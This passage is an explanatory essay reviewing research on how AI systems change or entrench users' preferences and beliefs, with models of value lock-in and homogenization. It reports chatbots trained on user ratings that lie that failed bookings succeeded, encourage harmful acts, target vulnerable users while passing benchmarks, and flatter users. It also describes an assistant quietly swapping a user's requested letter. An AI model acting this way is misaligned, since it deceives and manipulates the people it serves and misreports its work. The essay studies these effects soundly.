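Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site. Its simulated readers grew more interested in the topic of whichever article appeared at the top, and they used the site more or less often depending on how well that article suited them. The system's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Among systems above 60% accuracy, those with population-based training changed readers' interests more than equally accurate ones without it, so better learning could explain only part of the effect. After a few hundred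 steps, the site had usually lost all but one type of reader.

The researchers wrote the readers' reactions into the simulation, so the result is weak evidence about how easily real interests change. But it is relevant to how companies develop products. A team that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best figures after a month is also selecting based on delayed results, even if each version optimizes only for the next click.

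Krueger and colleagues distinguish hiding the incentive to change people's preferences from rewarding a system for preserving them, a distinction the initial reward objective does not make. A system with no incentive to change or preserve preferences leaves people free to change their minds because of a good argument.

### Pleasing users and changing them

In a DR-MDP, a system can raise its score by choosing actions the person already rates highly or by changing her so that she gives higher ratings. The total reward is the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask her to rate the same answer before and after months of use, then compare any change in her rating with the change among people who had not used the system.

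Experiments on chatbots have mostly found them pleasing people, sometimes by deceiving them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rated encouragement highly. It also learned to report success when a flight booking failed, since the user could not see the error. The lie gave the user a false belief but did not change her preference for getting the flight.

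In another setting, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. The simulation then had them enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. This is close to Bob's case, because training rewarded the chatbot for influencing people in ways that led them to give higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic, and the enjoyment that raised the ratings was part of their design.

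To try to fix the booking problem, the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, for example by casting doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. Training still rewarded it for changing what users wanted, because a user who no longer wants a flight has less reason to complain that it wasn't booked.

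Averages can also hide such behaviour. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) were no different from the original model's.

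Williams and colleagues used simulated users rather than real ones, but they argue that only a small minority of people would need to respond as the simulated users did for similar harm to occur in practice. They also point to a study by Wen and others in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about facts and code. The Williams study offers only weak evidence on whether longer horizons increase harm. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but training at that length was unstable, so the method may have missed an effect.

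### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Part of this pattern appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

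Before the launch, most of OpenAI's tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to launch the update, and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when user trials went well.

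The case is good evidence that training on approval can produce a model that people rate highly but its own developer considers bad for them. It is much weaker evidence of a preference loop. The model was in general use for only a few days, and OpenAI's account includes no measurements of whether users' preferences changed afterwards. People who already enjoyed agreement could have given the same ratings without changing. The flattery may have changed some of them, by strengthening a grievance or making ordinary answers seem cold, but a short trial that compares ratings of two versions cannot detect that.

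OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users get tired of flattery, as they do of clickbait. If they come to depend on it, they will still be satisfied a year later, and training on long-term satisfaction will reward the model for creating that dependence.

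## How faithful personalization can hold people to their past preferences

An assistant can entrench its user's old preferences even if it gains nothing by influencing her. Everything it knows about her comes from her past, so if its behaviour influences her, it may pull her back towards what she used to prefer. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a mathematical model of this idea in July 2026.

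### Two equations for a user and her assistant

The model treats a person's values as a position in a space with one dimension for each value. The simulations use 60 dimensions, but one is enough to see how it works. Say it measures how much weight a woman gives to privacy over convenience. Three positions matter:

- *V* is where she stands now.
- *M* is the assistant's stored picture of where she stands.
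- *E* is the position that would serve her best in the society she lives in.

*E* moves as the world changes. Cheap cameras and face recognition, for example, might make it wise to care more about privacy than before. Her position and the assistant's picture then change like this:

change in *V* per step = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* per step = λ(*V* − *M*)

In each step, AI influence moves her a fraction α of the way to the assistant's picture of her values, and her own learning about what works moves her a fraction *w* of the way to *E*. The assistant's picture moves a fraction λ, its learning rate, of the way to her current values. At λ = 0.1, the picture is a running average of her past values that gives recent ones more weight.

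Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that the more consistently an assistant acts on its picture of a user, the more she trusts it and the more it shapes what she values. They did not test this assumption. An assistant that carried out her wishes perfectly without affecting her values would have an α of zero.

The full simulations add random exploration and the influence of friends, but friends don't help much. When conditions change in the same way for everybody, social influence provably has no effect on the population's average lag, because people who are all behind can only pull each other towards their shared average.

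### How far behind she ends up

Suppose *E* moves at a constant speed, *v*. After a while she and the assistant move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant's equation then reads *v* = λ(*V* − *M*), so the gap between the two of them is

*V* − *M* = *v*/λ

Putting this into her equation gives *v* = −α*v*/λ + *w*(*E* − *V*), so her lag behind the world is

*E* − *V* = (α + λ)/(λ*w*) × *v*

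The model's default settings are λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002. Dividing each lag by *v* shows how many steps behind she is.

| AI influence (α) | Her lag behind the world | In steps | Gap between her and the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 0.02 |

Even with no AI influence, she is 20 steps behind the world, because learning takes time. At α = 0.5, she is 120 steps behind. But the assistant is always ten steps behind her, because it only has to keep up with her and she moves at the same speed in every row.

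Only the last column is easy for a developer to measure. If a company checked how well its assistant's picture of each user matched that user, it would get the same good result in all three cases.

Her lag can also be written as *v*/*w* × (1 + α/λ), where *v*/*w* is the lag she would have without the assistant. The assistant multiplies that lag by an amount that depends on how strong its influence is compared with how fast it learns. If the assistant in the bottom row updated five times as quickly, her lag would fall from 0.24 to 0.08. It would never fall to 0.04, the lag without the assistant, while the assistant had any influence. Tomašev and colleagues prove that with a constant drift every increase in α makes the outcome worse.

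### The trust trap

In the model, people use an assistant when it fits them. If *d* is the distance between *V* and *M*, the probability of use is

P = exp(−γ*d*²)

where γ is how much a poor fit puts people off. At the default γ of 5 and a gap of 0.02, users rely on the assistant 99.8% of the time in every row of the table. It handles nearly all their tasks, and it handles them according to its own picture, which is even further behind the world than they are. By the model's measure of how well things go for a user, the result falls from 99% of the maximum at α = 0 to 87% at α = 0.5. Use does not fall at all, so she is in the trust trap.

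Tomašev and colleagues describe the trap as a feedback loop in which a good fit leads to trust, trust to more use, and more use to more influence. Their equations include only part of this loop. Use affects how well the user's tasks turn out, but α stays the same however much she uses the assistant, so she would still feel its pull even if she stopped using it. Making the pull depend on use would hardly change the table, since use is close to 100% throughout, but it would matter if the gap grew wide enough for her to stop.

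Sycophancy can hide a wide gap. The researchers add a number *s*, between 0 and 1, for how much of the misfit the assistant conceals:

P = exp(−γ(1 − *s*)*d*²)

At the default settings, there is almost no misfit to hide. But if the assistant learns ten times more slowly (λ = 0.01), the gap is 0.2. A user then relies on an honest assistant 82% of the time, and on a sycophantic one that hides nine tenths of the misfit 98% of the time.

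Experiments give some support to the premise that people judge an assistant by how well it seems to fit them. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) offered people a choice of response styles in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also trusted a sycophantic model more, rating its competence and integrity higher.

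Personalization may itself make assistants more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 AI models on messages written to tempt them into agreeing when they should have corrected or questioned the user. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, so the same stored information that forms *M* could also raise *s*. But the study tested single replies to artificial users, and it measured agreement with what the user had just said. In the model, sycophancy means only hiding that the assistant's picture of the user is old, and an assistant could easily do one without the other.

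### After a sudden change

Conditions can also change suddenly, for example after a war or the arrival of a new technology. Tomašev and colleagues simulated this by moving *E* a distance of 0.8 in a random direction and counting the steps until users' average results returned to 90% of their earlier level. Recovery took longer the stronger the AI influence was, and recovery times rose sharply when strong influence (α above 0.25) was combined with slow learning (λ below 0.1). Just after a shock, the assistant's picture still matches the old conditions, so its influence works against what the user is learning about the new ones.

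A harsher test moved *E* by 1.5 at step 30 and ended at step 150. The population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but the one with α = 0.5 was still far behind at the end, and its members were still using their assistants heavily.

The researchers describe this second group as trapped, and they call the general problem "value lock-in". But an appendix to the paper proves that the population always returns to its steady course after a single shock. In the equations for one user at the default settings, the remaining distance halves about every 14 steps without AI influence, every 32 at α = 0.1, and every 89 at α = 0.5. At the end of that test, 120 steps after the shock, a user at α = 0.5 would still have over a third of the way to go. This is severe entrenchment, but it isn't lock-in, which would persist indefinitely. People would stay behind for good only if new shocks kept arriving before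 they had recovered from the last.

The same equations show why use stays high. A weakly influenced user adapts faster than the assistant updates its estimate of her preferences. The poor fit discourages her, and her use drops to around 70% before the assistant catches up. A strongly influenced user hardly changes, so the estimate still fits and her use never falls below about 94%, which gives her less warning even though she is further behind.

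### When institutions slow down too

So far the world has changed at its own pace, whatever people valued. But laws, schools and workplaces partly follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues therefore let *E* respond to the population:

change in *E* per step = *u* + κ(average *V* − *E*)

Here *u* is the speed at which outside forces such as technology would move conditions on their own, and κ is how strongly institutions follow what people value. Solving the three equations together gives the speed at which everything ends up moving:

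speed = *u* / [1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)]

With κ = 0.05, *u* = 0.002 and the other settings as before, society moves at half of *u* without AI influence, because institutions wait for people who are still learning. It moves at a third of *u* when α = 0.1 and a seventh when α = 0.5. The researchers call this "double stagnation". Assistants slow their users and the users slow the institutions, which leaves less change for anyone to adapt to.

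Measured fit is even more misleading here than in the table, because the assistant that slows society most would also appear to fit its users best. The gap between a user and her assistant is still the speed divided by λ, so it shrinks as society slows, from 0.01 without AI influence to about 0.003 at α = 0.5.

Users' own lag hardly shows the problem either. It rises only from 0.02 to 0.034, but would have reached 0.24 if the world had not slowed down with them. The model measures welfare by this lag, so by its standard double stagnation barely reduces welfare. Tomašev and colleagues call the world's speed "societal progress", but the slowdown is a loss only if the outside forces were pushing in a good direction.

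### If no set of values is best

The model assumes that each state of the world has a best set of values, *E*. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), whose ideas the model builds on, describes preferences in a way that makes this assumption hard to accept. It divides them into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity, and abstract values. The layers can conflict, and people partly form them by acting, choosing and even answering questions about what they want. On this view, the woman in the example may have no single position on privacy for the assistant to learn, and there may be no single position she ought to reach.

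Without *E* as a standard, we can no longer use the model to show that she is worse off, but we can still use it to show that the assistant slows the change in her preferences. If *E* is wherever her own experience is leading her, good or bad, then her lag at α = 0 is her baseline without AI, and the assistant causes any lag beyond that. At α = 0.5, the extra lag is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20, or 100 steps. This assumes that she would have been heading somewhere definite without the assistant. If she works out her view of privacy mainly in conversation with it, even the baseline is unclear.

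Because of these layers, one α and one λ are also unlikely to describe a whole person. An assistant may notice a change in someone's lunch order within a day but take years to notice a change in their conscience, because people reveal their conscience much less often.

### If the pull is not towards the past

The model also assumes that assistants draw people towards an average of their past values. In a different line of work, *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models one reader whose opinion shifts with the articles a recommender shows. According to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), the recommendations in that model instead made opinions more extreme, which increased engagement and strengthened the cycle.

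The difference can be added to the equations by having the assistant pull the woman towards a point 0.1 beyond its picture of her, on the side she already leans to. With α = 0.1, this shifts her final position by 0.2. If the world is moving the same way, she ends up ahead of it instead of behind, and the conclusion that personalization slows people down no longer holds. But the gap between her and the assistant is still 0.02, because it depends only on the assistant's own equation. It stays the same under any influence that leaves her moving at a steady speed. The finding that influence can't be inferred from a good fit is therefore more robust than the finding about which way people move.

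There are reasons to think some assistants do pull backwards. An assistant can do this without persuading anyone, just by choosing what its user hears about. In an extension of the model, the assistant filters part of what she learns about the world through its picture of her values, much as a news digest would. When it filters half of what she learns, her lag rises from 0.04 to 0.10 even when α is zero. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. An assistant that keeps choosing based on old preferences might have a similar effect, although those studies were about people's own choices.

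The closest experiment concerns actions. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that let what they had learned about a user override her latest instruction. In tests with controlled histories, six models generally kept to positions formed earlier in the conversation. Some resisted the new instruction, while others carried it out but changed the content. Yang then tested both behaviours on 360 people. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. When it quietly wrote a suspension letter instead of a cancellation letter, 75% sent its version, including 11 people whose stated final intention was still to cancel.

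This is worse than anything in the model, where assistants carry out individual requests faithfully and influence people only through conversation. The experiment is good evidence that an outdated picture of someone can redirect what she does, but it did not settle whether such a picture also changes what she values.

### If real people and assistants behave differently

Tomašev and colleagues did not fit their model to data on people. Nobody knows the value of α for any real assistant, and a step has no fixed length, so 120 steps could mean four months or a century. They also assume that influence grows in proportion to distance. But a user who finds her assistant old-fashioned might react against it and change faster.

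Evidence from assistants suggests that slow updating is a real problem. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a user's circumstances change without the user explicitly saying so. In one, somebody who cycles to work mentions a broken leg and later asks for a commuting plan. The best standard model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55% of the test questions correctly. In the simpler scenarios, when asked directly, it recognized 92% of the time that the old information no longer held, but it objected only 30% of the time when a request took that information for granted. So λ is not really one number, since a system can recognize that information is outdated and still act on it.

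Stronger models have come out since that test in May 2026, but the problem remained in November. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, blame memory systems that store what a user said without recording whether it still holds, and report that agents using them "often act on outdated or misapplied preferences". Both studies deal mostly with circumstances and tastes, which are easier to check than moral values.

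The model may exaggerate how much adults adapt. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used an American survey in which the same people answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. For each of 183 questions, they tested whether changes in people's answers lasted or people drifted back to a personal baseline. The baseline explanation fit the data better in 71% of 536 comparisons, and lasting change fit better in 16%. The rest were unclear.

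If most adults' values are settled, an assistant has little change to hold back. Its stored picture of a user already matches the user, so the pull between them is close to zero. Societies would then change mainly as younger people replace older ones. The model leaves this out because its population never ages or dies. Double stagnation would be much weaker among adults, and the people most worth studying would be those who grow up with an assistant.

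That conclusion would go too far. Vaisey and Kiley's method detects whether lasting change happened over about four years, but it cannot measure how many people changed. They also found more lasting change in behaviour, such as going to church or to bars, than in attitudes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer surveys that people's attitudes and values do change after major life transitions. Years of stored conversations would be least reliable as a guide to what someone wants at these times. An assistant might therefore have almost no effect on a person's values for a decade and then hold them back in the year after a divorce or a move abroad.

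### When a pull towards the past helps

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish good change from bad. It treats any movement of *E* as something people should follow, including an erosion of human rights. They note that strong attachment to earlier values could protect people in such cases. Such attachment can also be mostly harmless in a stable world, where those values still work.

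The AI's pull towards a user's past preferences could also help during passing panics. Suppose *E* jumps by 0.8 and returns after 20 steps. By then, a user without AI influence has moved about 0.5 towards a position that is about to become useless. With AI influence at α = 0.5, she has moved only 0.16. The same mechanism delayed her recovery from a lasting shock. The model's proposed remedy, a pull that weakens whenever a user falls behind, would loosen her attachment to her old values whether the shock lasts or passes.

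*Our Big Oops*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that modern societies are especially prone to bad cultural change. In the past, thousands of separate peasant cultures competed, and neighbours soon replaced any that adopted harmful norms. Now a single elite culture dominates the world, its norms change fast for reasons unrelated to survival, and failing cultures rarely disappear. If that is right, people who change with their society may not adapt well, and some resistance could be useful. But the essay also argues that our environment is changing unusually quickly, which makes old norms less reliable. It supports variety more than tradition, and assistants that tied everyone to the values of one decade would provide little variety.

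Some historical research fits the idea that tradition is more useful when conditions are stable. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, found that people care less about tradition today if their ancestors' climate varied more from one generation to the next. This evidence is weaker than it first appeared, because Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found several major inconsistencies between the published description of the individual-level analysis and its code. After they made the two consistent, the relationship was "more nuanced".

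A user might also want to be held to her past preferences. Yang does not object to an assistant that holds a user to an earlier rule if she authorized it. Alice gave this permission when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. The woman whose views on privacy are 120 steps out of date never gave it, and she has no particular reason to object, because her assistant seems to suit her perfectly.

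## How a shared model can fix beliefs across a population

Chatbot users usually share a model with millions of others, and developers train it partly on what those people write and how they rate its answers. What it tells one user may therefore come from other users, who may have got it from an earlier version of the model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change even with opposing evidence. The paper models beliefs rather than preferences, but what people want depends partly on what they believe, and the paper also applies its hypothesis to moral views.

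### Counting the same evidence again

Suppose 100 people and an AI want to know how often a new medicine causes headaches. (The model applies to any unknown number.) At each step, every person makes a new observation, which is right on average but noisy. Each person's *private estimate* is the plain average of her own observations. She also hears the AI's latest estimate and mixes the two into a *combined estimate*, giving more weight to whichever comes with more confidence. The AI sees only people's combined estimates. It mixes them in the same way and announces the result to everyone.

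Confidence here is a number that doubles when the amount of independent evidence doubles. The AI trusts each person to a degree λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to a degree λ₂. (Neither is the learning rate λ from the previous model.) A trust of 0.1 means that the listener counts a tenth of the confidence that the speaker reports. If the AI makes no observations of its own, then:

a person's confidence = confidence from her own observations + λ₂ × the AI's confidence

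the AI's confidence = λ₁ × the sum of everyone's confidence

Adding up confidence like this is correct when sources are independent, but these are not. The AI's estimate already includes what each person told it earlier, and each person's combined estimate already includes what the AI told her, so both sides count old evidence as new. Qiu and colleagues think the same mistake occurs in real systems, because developers treat human feedback as if the model had not influenced it, and users tend to see a chatbot as an objective third party.

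### The threshold

If λ₁ = 0.08 and λ₂ = 0.12, and each of the 100 people starts with one unit of confidence, the AI counts 0.08 of each unit, for a total of 8. Each person then counts 0.12 of the AI's 8 units and adds 0.96 to her own confidence. A unit of evidence therefore comes back as 0.96 units after one loop, 0.92 after the next, and so on. The total, including the original unit, approaches 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. This is still modest, because the group has a hundred times as much evidence as any one member. Everyone's combined estimate approaches the truth.

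If each trip returned more than it started with, the total would have no limit. Lock-in therefore occurs when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

where N counts the AI as well as the people. With N = 101 and the trust levels above, the left side is 0.96, just under the threshold. Five more users would raise it to 1.008. So would slightly more trust: at λ₁ = 0.10 and λ₂ = 0.12, the original 100 people reach 1.2. One early unit of evidence then comes back as about 9,100 units on its fiftieth trip, while real evidence has only built up steadily. New observations soon count for almost nothing.

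The theorem extends to cases where trust differs between people and changes slowly over time, as long as the products λ₁λ₂ for all the people add up to more than 1 by some fixed margin. Ten devoted users, each with trust levels of 0.3 and 0.4, contribute 10 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is enough to lock in the beliefs of everyone else who listens to the AI.

In the theorem as printed, the *private* estimate fails to reach the truth above the threshold. That can't be right, because a plain average of someone's own independent observations approaches the truth whatever the AI announces. Qiu and colleagues almost certainly meant the *combined* estimate, since the proof in Appendix B measures the error in that one. With this correction, even in a locked-in population, anyone who kept a separate record of her own observations would eventually have the right answer in it.

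### How wrong the shared belief would be

In the theorem, a belief counts as false if it never becomes exactly right, even if it is only slightly wrong. At a product of 1.2, the equations give a final belief about as accurate as the average of 2,200 observations, 22 from each person. If a single observation is typically off by 10 percentage points, the population would settle on a figure that is off by about 0.2 percentage points, an error most people would accept in an estimate of a medicine's side effects.

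The danger is greater when the early evidence shares a bias or the truth later changes, neither of which the model includes. If a scare story distorts everyone's first observations in the same direction, averaging them does not remove the error. Or suppose the manufacturer changes the medicine after step 100, and headaches rise from 10% of patients to 20%. All the observations after that step together carry about 0.01% of the weight, so the shared estimate would rise by about a thousandth of a percentage point, however long people went on observing. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people always catch up eventually after a single shock, but here they never would, so this is lock-in in the full sense.

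### If people allow for the echo

The result depends on people not realizing that the AI has been listening to them, because if they did, they could trust it less. With λ₁ at 0.10, reducing λ₂ from 0.12 to anything below 0.10 brings a group of 100 back under the threshold. But the more users there are, the less each can safely trust the AI, unless the AI also trusts each of them less. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, giving each of 100 people 1/100, the product would equal λ₂ for a group of any size, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

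A more careful user might subtract exactly what she had told the AI. This hardly helps, because the AI's estimate also contains the reports of 99 other people who have been listening to it. Even if everybody did this, the product would fall only from 1.2 to 1.188. The AI is better placed to correct the error. If it subtracted what it had previously told each person from what she now reports, only her own observations would be left, and everyone would approach the truth at any level of trust. This is much harder in practice than in the equations, because real developers don't know how much of a user's opinion came from their model.

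Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking, and knowledge that AI systems gain independently of people, as forces against lock-in. In their model, extra evidence would make the shared belief more accurate if it came early. Once confidence in that belief has grown out of control, new evidence helps only if it also makes people trust the AI less.

### When people average instead of adding

Two models from 2026 describe similar loops but differ on what makes them dangerous. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each person starts with one piece of information. People then repeatedly average their views with those of their acquaintances and an AI, so nobody's confidence can grow without limit. They always end up agreeing, with or without the AI, but the AI changes whose starting information counts most.

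Acemoglu and colleagues study a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly within their own group. If the AI updates slowly, some ways of weighting the two groups in its training data reliably improve on having no AI, but if it updates quickly, almost none do. In the previous section's model, faster learning helped because the world was changing and a slow assistant held its user back by falling behind. Here the truth stays the same, and a fast AI mostly learns from beliefs it has already influenced. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving it more than 80% of the training weight always makes the final consensus less accurate.

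Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, find a threshold like the one in the lock-in model, but for errors instead of confidence. For example, suppose people get 30% of their information from AI, and sharing on social networks magnifies errors by 30% each round. In the paper's basic equations, errors die out if people's checking removes 20% of them each round, but grow without limit if it removes only 10%. If sharing does not magnify errors, any amount of checking makes them die out, and retraining the AI on what people say cannot make them grow without limit. So a runaway loop needs something besides retraining to amplify the errors or beliefs being passed around, such as misplaced confidence or social media.

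### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also tested the idea in conversation, using 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave each copy an opinion from a Reddit debating forum. One of the four topics was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Another copy, playing an expert authority, saw the group's opinions and advised each member. Each member then updated its opinion according to an assigned level of trust.

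On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents began in two opposing camps with an average opinion near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The same move to an extreme occurred in eight runs.

The instructions explain some of this. They told agents that the authority had expertise, and they required each opinion to be an "unambiguous stance" of fewer than ten words that did not call the issue complex. The authority also had to choose one of the existing opinions, so a compromise was unlikely to last. The simulation introduced no new evidence, so it could not test the theorem's main claim that beliefs stay wrong while evidence against them accumulates.

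Groups of language models may also conform more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied a loop in which agents saw the group's accumulated recommendations but were not retrained. It cites an experiment by Shiiku and others in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

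### Signs of the loop in ChatGPT conversations

For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a year of logs from a site that mirrored ChatGPT, with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, then used language models to extract the concepts in the rest and pick out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they arranged all the concepts in a tree, from general to specific, then chose two at random and measured the size of the smallest branch containing both. Scores range from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones.

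If the loop narrows people's ideas, those ideas should become less diverse over time. The value-laden concepts in users' messages became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they doubt this explains such a large difference in moral and political concepts.

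They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure it did at all three switches they could study, and most of their other measures agreed. This is the best evidence in the paper, because most other influences on users change gradually. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having newer human data. If it answered political questions more cautiously, for example, people might ask fewer of them. The downturn would then reflect the model's effect on users, without any effect of users on the model.

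The final test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each user's identity, language and other factors. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07. None met the threshold of about 0.008 that a standard correction for running six tests would require, though that correction is too strict for measures that overlap this much. The agreement in direction across all six gives the hypothesis some support, but the result could easily be noise.

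Even a real fall in diversity would not show that beliefs had converged, because people can write about fewer moral subjects without changing their minds about any of them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomized experiments, such as one in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

Later papers have cited the finding more than they have tested it. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes it as only partial support for the hypothesis, because diversity rose in some periods. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) replicated earlier findings that AI assistance makes people's writing more alike, and found that the altered text argued for different conclusions. This shows a one-way effect on texts, but not whether the writers came to believe the new conclusions or whether a later model learned from them.

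### Accepting the default

People's work can become more alike even if nobody changes their mind. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) consider a journalist who asks a chatbot to draft an article. The draft has the political slant of an average journalist, which isn't quite hers. She can accept the draft, spend time explaining what she wants, or spend longer writing the article herself.

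Castro and colleagues assume a user picks whichever option burdens her least, counting a poor match as a burden. The table applies their formulas to the settings from one of their examples. A user's distance from the average taste is given in standard deviations. The mismatch is the average squared distance between what she wanted and what she gets.

| Distance from average taste | What she does | Mismatch |
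|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepts the default | 0 |
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accepts the default | 0.72 |
| 2 | Explains what she wants | 0.36 |
| 5 | Works alone | 0 |

Slightly unusual users lose most of their voice because they are close enough to the average that correcting the draft isn't worth the effort. People with stranger tastes do explain what they want, but the AI still pulls them towards the middle, so a user at 2 ends up at about 1.6 on average. With these settings, about 61% of users accept the default.

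If the AI leans slightly to one side, everyone who accepts the default takes on that full lean. Overall satisfaction hardly changes, because the default moves closer to nearly half of the users and further from the rest. A company that monitored only satisfaction could therefore shift the slant of a country's journalism without noticing.

### When outputs collapse to a point

The next AI may train on these articles. They are more alike than the journalists' actual views, so it forms too narrow a picture of what journalists want. It then pays less attention to unusual requests, users must explain themselves in more detail to get the same result, and some give up. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenization "death spiral". If everyone uses the AI, the outcome depends on the people with the most unusual tastes:

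- If there is a limit to how unusual anyone's taste can be, every output eventually becomes identical, after a finite number of rounds. The most anyone can lose by accepting the default is fixed, while the cost of getting a different result keeps rising until it exceeds that loss for everybody.
- If there is no such limit but the variance of tastes is finite, outputs never become completely identical in a finite time. Somebody is always far enough from the default to keep explaining. Diversity may still shrink towards zero.
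- If extreme tastes are so common that the variance is infinite, the variance of outputs stays infinite too.

Castro and colleagues proved these results for symmetric distributions of taste. For the bell curve, which belongs to the middle case, they believe diversity shrinks to zero but have not proved it. Simulations can't settle the question because a computer has to cut off the curve's extremes, which turns it into the first case. Real populations also seem closest to the first case, since there is always a most unusual person, but the theorem does not show how many rounds the collapse would take.

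People can stop the collapse by working without the AI. As its drafts become more uniform, people with unusual tastes stop using it, and their own work puts variety back into the training data. The AI then improves, they return, and the decline begins again. Diversity rose and fell this way in the simulations, and Castro and colleagues proved that it never falls below a certain positive level. This protection weakens if people forget how to do the work themselves. Who produces the human work matters more than how much of it there is. Outputs kept 57% of the original variance when 1% of the training data came from the people with the most unusual tastes, but only 5% when half of it came from people near the average.

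People's tastes never change in this model, so the loop works only through what they produce. An AI that learns from that output would still infer that nearly everyone wants the default. Castro and colleagues note that the effect could be stronger if using the AI also changed people's tastes.

Retraining does not always lead to a spiral. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models a population of writers who each have a preferred style but move part of the way towards a shared model's style. If everyone moves 80% of the way, the differences between them shrink to a fifth of their original size. Retraining the model on their writing changes the shared style but does not shrink the differences further, because everyone still moves 80% of the way. A spiral would require people to conform more as the AI narrows.

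### Similar wording and similar ideas

Computer code can show which choices people leave to an AI. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 entries to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number, or seed, for their random choices. Programmers already liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and after ChatGPT's release its share grew about three times as fast as before. By May 2026, 91.9% of entries with a seed used 42. The code's wording also became more alike, but the methods for solving the problems stayed as varied as before.

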